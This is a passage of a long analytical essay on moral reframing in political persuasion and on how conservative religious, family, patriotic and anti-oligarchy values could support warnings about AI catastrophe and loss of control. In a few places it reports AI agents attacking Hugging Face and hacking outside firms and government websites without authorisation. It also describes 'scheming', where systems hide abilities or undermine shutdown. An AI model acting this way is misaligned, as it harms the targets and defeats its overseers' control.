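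The 73 per cent figure probably overstates how many liberals would reframe in practice. The workshop was imaginary, and the liberal message attacked "greedy corporations", which many participants thought would antagonise conservatives. Some may have chosen the other message only to avoid insulting conservatives.

If people mostly fail to think of reframing, teaching should help. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, tested an online course called Perspectives, which includes a lesson on moral foundations. Students took a six-question quiz in which they picked the best moral argument to offer a liberal or a conservative on subjects such as health care and police budgets. Those who had finished the course chose the reframed argument 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for students still waiting to take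 it. The analysis covered 320 of the 775 students who joined the study. In a second study of 300 students, which had no control group, the average score rose from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 6 over a semester.

Students learned what the course taught, but the lesson itself may have been wrong. For a conservative listener, the quiz accepted only appeals to loyalty or purity. Reinero and colleagues found that most conservatives put care first, so a student who chose care for a conservative might have lost a mark for a good answer. Picking an answer from a list is also much easier than writing one. Two of the three researchers work for the institute that makes the course.

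### Liberals' reluctance to share conservative language

A campaign also needs its supporters to share its messages. In *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces*, Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues (2026) studied whether people will share a message for a cause they support when the message uses the other side's moral language. Dolan (2026) describes their five experiments in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*.

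Two experiments, with 378 and 392 participants, concerned abortion. Liberals were less willing to share a message for abortion rights based on the sanctity of the family, social order and spiritual purity than one based on autonomy and rights. Conservatives were about equally willing to share an anti-abortion message based on either set of values. The same difference appeared in two larger experiments on immigration. In one, 1,468 people considered a message against separating migrant families, and in the other, 922 considered one for stronger border control. The researchers asked some participants about posting publicly and others about endorsing the message anonymously, and found some evidence that liberals' reluctance was slightly greater in public.

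The last experiment, with 389 people, suggested a reason. Liberals thought that sharing a message about loyalty or purity would help spread conservative values, and those who thought so were less willing to share it. This correlation doesn't prove that the belief caused the reluctance. The difference between the two sides fits surveys in which conservatives endorse both sets of values and liberals mainly endorse one, so a conservative who defends border control by appealing to compassion is still using a value he holds.

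Most of this evidence concerns what people said they would share, and the samples leaned liberal. Refusing to share a reframed message may also be sensible, because a liberal's online friends are probably mostly liberals, who already support abortion rights and might be puzzled by an argument from spiritual purity. The experiments did not ask people to send the message to a conservative relative, the kind of person it was meant to persuade. They do suggest that a campaign cannot rely on liberal supporters to spread a message that appeals to conservative values.

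### How the source changes the effect

The messenger's politics also affects how well a reframed message works. ScienceBlog's *Moral foundations theory* describes a 2020 study of fossil fuels by Hurst and Stern that varied both the argument and the messenger. The conservative version argued that the country should stop depending on energy from countries linked to terrorism. The liberal version blamed corporate profits and called renewable energy a "compassionate and equitable choice". The researchers told the 924 liberal and conservative participants that the message came from a liberal, neutral or conservative nonprofit.

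The conservative argument's advantage among conservatives was especially clear when they thought a conservative organisation had sent it. If reframing works partly because readers infer that the author is on their side, an author who follows Rawls's rule and admits that she doesn't share their values loses that benefit, though she may gain some trust by being candid. Hurst and Stern's study can't show how readers would respond to such an admission, because its labels identified which side an organisation was on, not whether its staff believed the argument.

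Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla raise a related doubt about the experiments with Scott Miller, a fictional Democratic candidate. Participants who read his patriotic speech also read that he held traditional principles, so they may have responded well because they took him for a sincere patriot. A real candidate who had long used different rhetoric might seem to be pandering.

The simplest solution is to ask a believer to make the argument, as reformers did when Pat Nolan spoke to fellow conservatives about prisons. A believer doesn't need to pretend, and the audience has more reason to trust him. The method still raises a question about candour, because the liberal and centrist funders of that work mostly stayed in the background. If they kept quiet for fear that conservatives would dismiss a sound argument once they learned who had funded it, they were doing what Breakey describes.

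### Moral arguments and willingness to compromise

A moral argument can persuade someone and also make them more stubborn. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, which reports three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans. The first experiment was about crime-surveillance technology, and the other two were about hiring algorithms. Some participants read moral arguments that the technology harmed people, violated their liberty or treated them unfairly. Others read practical arguments that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read a neutral description.

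Moral and practical arguments turned people against the technology to a similar degree. But people who read a moral argument came to see their opinion as more a matter of right and wrong, while those who read the practical argument came to see it as less so. The latter change was not statistically significant in the first experiment.

The researchers measured compromise only in the third experiment. In one task, participants negotiated for real money with someone who held the opposite view. Each chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both chose the same one. People who had read the moral argument conceded less than the control group. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations, so roughly 56 per cent of them would concede less than the average person in the control group, compared with 50 per cent if the argument had no effect. Readers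 of the moral argument were also more willing to support a candidate for mayor who shared their view and refused to bargain. In the negotiation, people who had read the practical argument were not significantly more willing to compromise than the control group.

The effect is small, and it comes from one experiment on a subject that few people had strong party loyalties about. The researchers also tested moral arguments in general, not arguments that borrow an opposing side's values. In the first experiment, they had expected the harm argument to work best on people whose views rested on concern about harm, and the liberty argument on people concerned about liberty, but they found no such pattern. The result is a reason to consider a practical argument when the advocate expects to need a deal. For example, a legislator whom Right on Crime persuaded with budget figures may be easier to bargain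 with than one who now believes that long sentences are a sin. The result does not favor the usual moral argument over a reframed one, because both may make people more stubborn.

### Whether borrowing a value strengthens it

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla report the linguist George Lakoff's objection that appealing to conservative values may also activate the rest of a conservative's ideology. On this view, a liberal who praises the purity of the national parks may win a little support for conservation but also reinforce a concern with purity that makes the listener more hostile to immigrants. Other critics go further and say that loyalty, authority and purity should not count as moral values, because people who endorse them strongly also tend to hold authoritarian attitudes.

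Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla reply to the critics that a value such as loyalty is not immoral in itself, and that the morality of an appeal depends on the actions it supports. Against Lakoff, they point out that most self-described conservatives do not hold firmly conservative views on every issue. Someone can therefore care about the nation without accepting everything conservative politicians say in its name. A reframed argument may even weaken the link between patriotism and conservative positions, by giving a patriot a reason to support same-sex marriage.

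The persuasion experiments support this reply, but only for the advocate's own cause. The patriotic article on same-sex marriage made conservatives less opposed to it, whereas it should have made them more opposed if patriotic language mainly activated a reader's wider conservatism. But the researchers asked only about marriage, so they would have missed a reader who moved left on marriage and right on military spending. Asking the same readers about several unrelated policies would test Lakoff's claim properly.

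Even if Lakoff is right that appealing to a value strengthens it, whether that is a drawback depends on who is speaking. Sullivan wanted conservatives to value marriage and would have been glad if his essay made them value it more. A liberal who thinks patriotism does more harm than good would have to weigh any gain for her cause against that harm.

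## Religious and family values in warnings about AI catastrophe

On 21 May 2025 two evangelical ministers allied with President Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent him an open letter about artificial intelligence. Rodriguez had spoken at the 2017 inauguration and Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The ministers asked for an advisory council that included people of faith to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They welcomed tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

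The letter mentions catastrophe, mostly by citing researchers' warnings of massive suffering and a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI might plausibly end the world. The ministers' request for an advisory council was very small for the danger they described, since a council could not stop a company from building such a machine. They also gave little religious argument for the warning. They wrote that nearly all religions warn against a world without work or guardrails, which concerns idleness and excess more than extinction.

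The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, helped to circulate the letter. It hosts the letter on one of its websites as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), with a form for new signatories, and Perrigo reports that its representatives also shared it with journalists. The institute employs a Catholic theologian, Brian Boyd, as its liaison with American religious groups, as Camosy notes in *One theologian's work on a Catholic approach to AI*. Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders among the first signatories, and the list later passed 30. A conservative who distrusts AI safety groups might want to know about the institute's involvement before deciding how much the signatures prove. That involvement does not show that the ministers were insincere or that the institute wrote their letter.

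Other religious writers have argued more fully from their faith. They appeal to the belief that God made human beings in his image, the ban on making idols, parents' authority over their children, and the sanctity of life. Some of these values support a warning about AI catastrophe much better than others.

### Human beings made in God's image

The first chapter of Genesis says that God made human beings in his own image. An argument from that belief to a limit on AI has this form:

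1. Every human being bears God's image and so has a worth that does not depend on ability.
2. Advanced AI threatens that worth, or the people who have it.
3. So society should limit advanced AI.

Pope Leo XIV made human dignity the theme of *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) published in May 2026. Leo is not a conservative in the American sense, but his teaching carries authority with the many American conservatives who are Catholic. He called for regulation of AI, opposed letting machines make lethal decisions in war, and denied that AI systems are persons. He also criticised transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond human nature.

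Levin notes in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical* that the encyclical does not explicitly mention catastrophic risk or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental task). The Vatican's January 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova* had mentioned both, and it raised the possible destruction of humanity when discussing autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* criticizes the new text as soft by comparison and says the head of an AI company would happily receive a lecture about data sovereignty and water consumption. In September 2026, The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* reported that Leo had renewed his warnings. The headline refers to an apocalypse, but the dangers in the newspaper's summary are autonomous warfare and unchecked automation.

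The omission is less surprising if dignity is the starting point. *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (2026), an editorial in the Jesuit magazine America, holds that God's action gives people an origin and a destination that no machine shares. On this view AI, however clever, cannot take human worth away and can only lead people to forget it, for example when they treat a worker as an inferior piece of equipment.

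Charles Camosy, a moral theologian and bioethics professor at the Catholic University of America, makes a similar argument in *It's Time for Pro-Lifers to Engage the AI Revolution*, published in First Things on 6 November 2026. He addresses the pro-life movement just after it lost ballot measures in Virginia, Nevada and Missouri. He thinks most Americans value a human life for its abilities or because somebody wants it, and so accept the killing of a fetus that cannot yet feel pain or think about itself. He urges pro-lifers to use the debate over AI to challenge that view, without automatic loyalty to the Republican Party.

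AI is useful for this purpose because machines now do well at reasoning, which many people thought made humans special. In *The massive opportunity hidden inside the AI revolution* (2026), Camosy asks whether rationality is humanity's defining characteristic, now that AI is starting to surpass human reasoning. Anyone who bases human worth on reasoning must either rank a machine above a newborn baby or look for another basis for the baby's worth.

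That is a good argument about who counts morally, but it would be equally good if AI were perfectly safe. Camosy does take larger dangers seriously. In August 2025 he said it was "not too late" to "put the genie back in the bottle" (Catholic News Agency, 2025). His article *Pope Leo's encyclical comes just in time* (2026) concerns "perhaps existential dangers", according to the summary on America Magazine's author page, *Charles C. Camosy*. But those dangers need a separate argument, because the case against judging people by their abilities does not show that AI might kill them.

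In Genesis 9, God forbids murder because people bear his image, which would make killing all of humanity the worst offence against that image. This argument is close to the one from the sanctity of life and has the same difficulties.

The first chapter of Genesis is more useful for warnings about loss of control. In it, God gives people dominion, or rule, over the earth. A machine that permanently took decisions away from humans would take over a task that believers think God assigned to people, even if it treated them kindly. Evangelical leaders came close to saying this in a 2019 statement of principles on AI from the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm. They said no one should use technology to usurp the dominion God entrusted to humanity.

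The belief in Genesis that God gave humans dominion over the earth is probably the best religious premise for a warning about loss of control. A listener can still use it to defend building AI, because building powerful tools is one way of exercising dominion. The advocate then has to show, more from engineering than from Genesis, that a particular machine would rule its makers rather than serve them.

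### The sin of making an idol

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, argued against superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) in religious terms at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. The conference is an annual meeting of politicians and intellectuals on the nationalist right. Miller called superintelligence a false god that would ruin everything his listeners loved. He asked for an immediate worldwide end to its development, backed by strict laws and treaties, and for a campaign to shame anyone who tried to build it.

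Miller began with the risk of human extinction, which he put at well over 50 per cent. But he said many people seemed strangely unconcerned when he talked about it, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that superintelligence would then ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He said the people building AI had replaced traditional faith with the hope of summoning a "sand-god", so called because computer chips are made from sand.

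The argument from idolatry has three steps.

1. It is a grave sin to worship something people have made or to try to take the Creator's place.
2. People who build superintelligence are doing this, or are leading others to do it.
3. So nobody should build it.

Religious conservatives will accept the first step, and some people in the industry have given evidence for the second. Perrigo recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged colleagues to chant "feel the AGI". Sargeant's *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid* (2026) describes people who want AI so that they can "build God". *Antiqua et Nova* says that substituting a human artefact for God is idolatry, and warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seem to.

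However, the evidence concerns only some of the people building AI. Camosy argues in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026) that transhumanism has a foothold in the industry, but that many people at AI companies share the Church's view of humanity. The charge of idolatry does not obviously apply to an engineer who goes to Mass on Sunday and hopes to cure cancer.

A deeper problem is that idolatry and danger are separate objections to AI. A machine that nobody worships might still kill everyone. If engineers proved that they could control a superintelligence completely, a believer who opposes it as an idol would have as much reason to oppose it as before. The objection to idolatry can therefore support a ban, but it gives little evidence about whether catastrophe is likely. It is also a poor basis for a rule that would allow superintelligence once its makers had shown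 it to be safe.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, connects the two more successfully in Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. He fears people will inadvertently set up a "new, lifeless authority" and insists that AI must remain a tool. An idol in this sense is something people make and then obey, which is close to what AI researchers mean by loss of control. Benanti concludes that building systems nobody can control is morally unacceptable.

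Some Protestants prefer the story of the Tower of Babel, in which people build a tower to make a name for themselves and God confuses their language and scatters them. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and Methodist minister, told Evangelicals Now for its article *AI takeover* that people since Babel have used technology to seek fame, fortune and security outside God. The story suits a warning about pride but is weaker as a warning about extinction, because God stops the builders before they finish and a listener may expect him to do so again.

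Miller's speech also raises the question of sincerity. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* quotes him calling AI developers "apostates to our faith", yet Miller was an atheist for decades and now calls himself agnostic. He does have his own reasons for the argument, since he regards the wish to replace humanity with machines as dangerous and thinks many people in AI safety have been too dismissive of religion. But "our faith" suggests he is a believer, and Rawls's condition for arguing from other people's beliefs requires a speaker to make clear that he does not assert them, which Miller could have done by saying "your faith".

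### Parents' authority over children

At the same conference, two advocates of online safety for children, Michael Toscano and Clare Morell, spoke in a session on technology and the family. Senator Josh Hawley, who had just announced an investigation of Meta over its chatbots' conversations with children, attacked the AI companies in his own speech. The argument behind this campaign is easy to state:

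1. Parents have the right and the duty to decide how their children grow up.
2. AI companies are shaping children without their parents' agreement.
3. So the law should restrict what the companies offer to children.

The linking premise is strong, because parents can read the conversations and see the effects. But the conclusion is about a more immediate harm than AI catastrophe. In October 2025, Hawley helped introduce a bill that would ban AI companions for minors. Even if Congress passed it in full, companies would still be free to build a superintelligence.

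Miller tried to extend the argument by warning that superintelligent tutors would give AI companies control over the next generation's beliefs. He doubted that the tutors would teach family values or Christianity. He also predicted that AI would take every job, so that fathers could no longer provide for their families and each child would become a ward of the state. These would be serious losses of control, but mostly to companies and governments, and they could happen without any machine escaping its makers. If machines did take control from everyone, parents would lose their authority along with judges, generals and voters, so the appeal to parents would add little to the general warning.

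An advocate who wants to warn parents about extinction would do better to appeal to their duty to keep their children alive than to their right to choose a tutor. Miller appealed to that duty when he told his audience that he had two toddlers and that dangerous superintelligence might arrive before they finished high school. The duty is a form of care, the value that Reinero and colleagues found most conservatives put first. The appeal requires no religious belief, and it applies directly to a danger that threatens every child.

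Parental authority can also be an argument against restrictions. Parents who homeschool may want an AI tutor and resent an official who forbids it. Comparing AI to children can also backfire. WORLD reports that Melania Trump, the first lady, told a White House task force on AI in education that people should treat AI as they would their own children, "empowering but with watchful guidance". Brad Littlejohn, who wrote the article, objected that children's interests must come far above those of AI. The comparison also doesn't help people who warn about loss of control, since parents expect their children to grow up and stop obeying them.

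### From the sanctity of life to a limit on superintelligence

A warning about extinction that appeals to the sanctity of life needs a longer argument than it first appears to. The appeal seems the most direct one available because extinction would end every human life.

1. Innocent human life is sacred.
2. So nobody may expose innocent people to a serious risk of death without a grave reason.
3. Building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control would expose everyone to such a risk.
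4. The expected benefits are not a grave enough reason.
5. A legal limit would reduce the risk.
6. No competing value outweighs these considerations.

The conclusion is that governments should forbid anyone to build a superintelligence until its makers can show that they can control it.

Pro-life listeners already accept the first premise, but the second reopens the old dispute over what "pro-life" covers. The Christian leaders who opposed the campaign against mercury pollution reserved the term for cases where someone intends to kill, and AI companies do not intend to kill anybody. The second premise, however, forbids recklessness, as most people's morality does, without imposing an unlimited duty to save lives. We blame a drunk driver before he hits anyone, even though he has no wish to kill. The Catechism of the Catholic Church also forbids exposing someone to mortal danger without grave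 reason, so a Catholic can accept the premise on the Church's authority. Someone who keeps the word "pro-life" for abortion may still call it a matter of ordinary prudence.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is factual. Evangelicals Now reports that in early September 2026 a leading researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The warning came after a swarm of AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face without authorisation in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that within a year a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet. Gina Christian's *Experts* (2026), an article for the Catholic service OSV News, reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international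 effort to pace automated AI development.

How high the risk has to be to persuade a listener depends on how the listener understands the sanctity of life. Someone who counts lives can multiply the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion, by the chance of extinction. A 10 per cent chance means 820 million expected deaths. Even a 1 in 300 chance means about 27 million, slightly more than the number of lives that conservative groups credited PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, with saving. These figures are only as reliable as the probabilities behind them, which nobody can measure the way an insurer measures the risk of fire.

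Someone who thinks mainly in terms of prohibitions will ask whether the people building superintelligence may impose the risk at all. Every driver puts other people in a little danger, but hardly anyone calls that a sin. Miller compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, with experts disagreeing only about whether one chamber is loaded or five. If even the lower figure is right, about 17 per cent, the risk is too large to compare with driving. A listener who thinks the true figure is one in a million can accept that it is wrong to impose a serious risk on others and still carry on as before.

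Anyone defending the fourth premise has to answer the hope that superintelligence would save lives. Moore and Rodriguez suggested building AI tools that cure diseases without building machines that escape control. Their answer works if the more limited tools can find most of the cures, which is plausible for some diseases and unknown for others. Benanti's account suggests another answer, based on consent. A surgeon may endanger a patient because the patient agrees to the operation, but the public has not agreed to superintelligence. Benanti would require clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely.

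The Future of Life Institute set the same two conditions in October 2025, when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. FedScoop reported more than 700 signatories to that statement. The overlap suggests that believers and secular campaigners can endorse the same policy for different reasons.

Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* supports the fifth premise with the precedent of human cloning. At the turn of the century, the Church was among many institutions that opposed it. Vatican documents, national laws and non-binding international statements helped to create a taboo that has largely held for 20 years. The case shows that people can decline to build something they may be able to build. But a taboo on superintelligence would have to withstand much stronger incentives, because companies and governments expect profit and military advantage from AI, and cloning a person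 never promised much of either.

Values such as national strength and limited government may lead people to reject the argument's sixth premise. The sanctity of life became a decisive objection to PEPFAR, but it is unlikely to become one to a limit on superintelligence, which has no obvious connection with abortion. A pro-life audience could still distrust the messenger. Much of the money for work on AI risk has come from effective altruism, a movement that draws on the ideas of Peter Singer, a philosopher who has defended killing some severely disabled newborns. Camosy, who wants new laws to protect such babies, would be a safer messenger for this audience.

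Even if every premise holds, the argument covers only catastrophes in which AI kills people. It would not apply to a superintelligence that took permanent control but kept everyone alive and comfortable. To object to that outcome, a believer would have to appeal to dominion or to Benanti's warning about a lifeless authority.

### Whether God would let humanity end

Some Christians believe that God will not let humanity end in this way. The evangelical leaders who signed the 2019 statement wrote that they did not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or supplant humanity as his image-bearers. A commenter on *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that a similar belief explained why the encyclical does not discuss the danger. The commenter's guess was that the end of humanity has to be compatible with the Second Coming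 of Christ, and a takeover by machines is hard to reconcile with that. The guess comes from an outsider, and it is less plausible because the Vatican did discuss the danger in *Antiqua et Nova*.

The belief that people will be on earth to see Christ return rules out extinction at most. A disaster could still kill half of humanity or leave the survivors under a machine's control. The Bible describes a flood, plagues and the exile of a whole nation, so a believer can hardly expect God to prevent every catastrophe.

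Believers have answered the objection in practice by treating God's plan as a reason to act. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops wrote about nuclear weapons that theirs was the first generation since Genesis with the power to virtually destroy God's creation, and that they could not stay silent. Moore and Rodriguez told Trump that God had placed him in office for "such a time as this". The phrase comes from the Book of Esther, in which a Jewish queen must decide whether to risk her life to stop a massacre. Her cousin tells her that if she keeps silent, rescue will come from elsewhere, but she and her family will perish. On this reading, God will keep his promise whatever people do, but those who fail to act may still be destroyed.

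### Whether talk of superintelligence overrates machines

Other believers think warnings about superintelligence overestimate machines. David Watts, a biophysicist who spoke to Evangelicals Now, called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist worldview. He implies that if the mind is more than a physical process, engineers cannot expect to build one by adding computers. He also noted that robots need electricity and people do not, and that rival superintelligent factions would probably fight each other. John Wyatt, of the AI Christian Partnership, thought extinction "overblown". Gavin Merrifield, of Christians in Science, suspected that AI companies were urging caution because their investments looked shaky. Outside the churches, CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* praises the Vatican for addressing present harms while policymakers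 obsess over "science fiction".

The point about materialism shows that a machine may lack a soul, but a machine can be dangerous without one, just as a virus can be dangerous without a mind. The evangelical letter describes machines that are smarter than people without attributing any spiritual status to them, and Camosy accepts that AI is surpassing human reasoning while denying that reasoning is what makes people human. A believer can therefore hold that a machine will never be a person and still fear what it can do. Watts's other points are not very reassuring, since people would have to notice the danger before they cut the power, and a war between superintelligent machines could kill bystanders. Wyatt himself expects that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people.

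Merrifield's suspicion is reasonable, since a company may gain from making its product sound powerful. But he also observed that people outside the companies had called for caution for years, and the share price cannot explain their warnings. By contrast, Brian Patrick Green, who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI ethics, told OSV News that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do and that others should respect their judgment. Matthew Sanders, whose company makes an AI system trained on Catholic teaching, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue".

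### Whether limits would hold back healing

The objection most likely to appeal to a pro-life audience is that AI can save lives. Christians founded many of the world's hospitals, and Moore and Rodriguez cited that history to show that they favour science. Human Life Review, a journal opposed to abortion, describes how many on its side celebrate AI's productive powers while others fear surveillance and job losses. If AI could find a treatment for a fatal childhood disease, delaying AI would also lead to deaths.

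The usual reply is to distinguish the technology from a particular use of it. The Christian scientists whom Evangelicals Now interviewed agreed that simply rejecting AI was not the answer. Littlejohn argued in WORLD that conservatives can denounce the industry's ideology or business model without denouncing AI itself. Miller, who wants to stop superintelligence, also advises a company that uses AI to match people who want to marry and have children. He defends this as a narrow system built for one job.

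That distinction is clear between a matchmaking app and a machine that outthinks everyone alive, but much less clear for a general system that designs drugs this year and helps design its own successor the next. A believer who accepts the sanctity argument but also wants the cures would need a law that sets the point between designing drugs and designing a successor where a company has to stop, and none of the four values can determine that point.

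## National loyalty, limited power and caution in warnings about AI catastrophe

On 15 September 2026 Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term, followed the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders onto the stage at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington meeting organised by the Future of Life Institute. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", not a progressive or conservative issue. Both men wanted tougher limits on AI, but they disagreed completely about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to keep all of the technology away from the Chinese Communist Party.

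The meeting came a week after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he believed the company was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agreed.

Bannon appealed to loyalty to the nation and to distrust of powerful elites. Other conservatives have appealed to an older value, caution about irreversible changes. None of these three values requires religious belief, and conservatives who oppose limits on AI hold them too.

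### Loyalty to the nation and its security

The patriotic argument for limiting AI has three steps.

1. The government must protect the nation from anything that could destroy or subjugate it.
2. Advanced AI could do that.
3. Limits on AI would make the nation safer.

Hardly any conservative would dispute the first step. The second is harder because AI could harm the United States under an enemy's control or under no one's, and these dangers call for different policies. Bannon spoke mainly about the danger from an enemy. He demanded "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology", and he wanted this before Congress turned to regulation at home. Cutting off the chips would slow China down, but it wouldn't protect against an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in California, except perhaps by giving American companies a longer lead, which they could choose to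 use to be more careful.

Vice President JD Vance has used one comparison for the misuse of AI and another for loss of control. Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) recalls that in Paris in 2025 he likened AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a hero of the American Revolution, and said both were "dangerous in the wrong hands". A sword does nothing until somebody picks it up, so the comparison leaves out loss of control. On the All-In Podcast in September 2026, he compared advanced AI to Frankenstein's monster, which turns on its maker. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told the AI companies, as reported in Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). He did not say that they were building a monster, and he told reporters that Americans should not be scared of anything. But he accepted most of what people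 who warn of AI catastrophe want a conservative to accept, which is that a company building such a monster should stop.

Patriotism does apply to loss of control if the listener sees that a machine that obeys nobody is not an American weapon, even if Americans built it. This has become easier to argue now that American companies have disclosed that their own models hacked outside firms and government websites (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). If Chinese agents had done the same, national-security conservatives would have called it an attack.

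### Whether a pause would hand the lead to China

Most Republicans draw the opposite conclusion from the same loyalty. At a 30 September Senate hearing on those hacking incidents, Senator Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but did not want to "fall behind China".

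Their argument against a pause by the United States alone is close to decisive for anyone who puts national security first. If the United States stops and China does not, a government that uses AI to watch its own people still builds the dangerous machine. Americans would then run much the same risk of losing control and would also have lost their military advantage, perhaps for good. Trump added in a post that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

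It is much weaker against a limit that both countries keep. Consider a listener who counts a result as good only if America finishes ahead and people stay in control of the machines. The chance of a good result is the chance that America finishes ahead multiplied by the chance that nobody loses control. Suppose that America has an 80 per cent chance of finishing ahead if both countries race or both slow down, but only 40 per cent if it slows down alone, and that slowing down together removes four-fifths of the risk of losing control. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the disagreement depends on.

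| | If racing carries a 10% risk of losing control | If racing carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result if both countries race | 72% | 40% |
| If America slows down alone | 36% | 20% |
| If both slow down | 78% | 72% |
| Highest chance of Chinese cheating at which a deal still beats racing | 15% | 62% |

The last row assumes that if China cheats, America ends up where it would have been had it slowed down alone. Even this listener, who regards Chinese supremacy as no better than extinction, should prefer a joint limit to a race if China is likely enough to keep it. The greater the danger from AI, the greater the risk of cheating he can accept. If he thinks that danger is negligible, he should not accept any risk of cheating.

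So Sanders and Bannon disagree mostly about facts, in particular how likely companies are to lose control of AI and whether inspectors could catch cheating. In his essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments only "to the extent possible", because compliance is hard to verify. Training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find than hidden software, but an inspector would still need to know what the chips were doing. The Chinese government has its own reason to cooperate, because a party that insists on ruling everything has a great deal to lose to a machine it cannot control. That makes a deal possible, but it isn't grounds for trusting China, and a patriotic advocate who doesn't address verification will lose this audience.

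### Distrust of concentrated power

"The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," Bannon told the Pro-Human Assembly. This was the part of his speech closest to Sanders's, and it belongs to the populist strand of conservatism. Written out, the argument runs:

1. No person or group should hold power that nobody else can check.
2. Advanced AI would give a few people that kind of power.
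3. So the law should limit what they can build or do with it.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has developed this argument further than any other Republican. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism Conference that America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man and that AI threatens his liberty, according to the summary from Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). Hawley described twenty years of smartphones, social media and algorithms as a transfer of power "from us to them". He said AI would speed up the transfer by putting truckers, factory workers and bank clerks out of work while enriching the companies that replaced them. In June 2026 he told the Teamsters union that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union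 agenda* (2026).

Hawley (2026), in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, an opinion article for The Free Press, calls AI a question of self-government and warns against "technocratic oligarchy". He ends with C. S. Lewis's fear that the conquest of nature becomes the conquest of some men by other men. This is a strong argument about jobs and corporate power, but despite the article's title, the rulers he fears are human, which is a different danger from loss of control. An oligarch can rule through a machine only if it obeys him, and if it escapes, he loses his power along with everyone else. When Hawley turns to safety, he writes that the most dangerous frontier of AI is "your child's bedroom", and his evidence is a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

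OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in September 2026 that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that one company or person could use it to impose a worldview on everyone else. He said that avoiding both meant walking "a narrow middle path". Measures against one danger can make the other worse. Keeping the most capable models inside two or three guarded laboratories would make them easier to watch, but it would also make those laboratories very powerful. Letting everyone download the models would spread the power, but nobody could then recall a dangerous one.

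An advocate can still extend the argument to loss of control over AI by asking why unchecked power is bad. If it is bad because nobody can remove the ruler or hold him accountable, then a machine in charge would be worse than any oligarch, since voters could not remove it, courts could not punish it, and it would not grow old. But a listener whose real complaint is that rich Californians look down on him has no particular reason to accept this extension.

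### What Hawley's bill would do about loss of control

Hawley's legislation deals with loss of control much more directly than his speeches do. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who refused, or who released a system without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would collect data on "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and "scheming", where a system deceives its operators by hiding its abilities or undermining their power to shut it down. They would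 also advise Congress on whether such systems might threaten humanity's existence.

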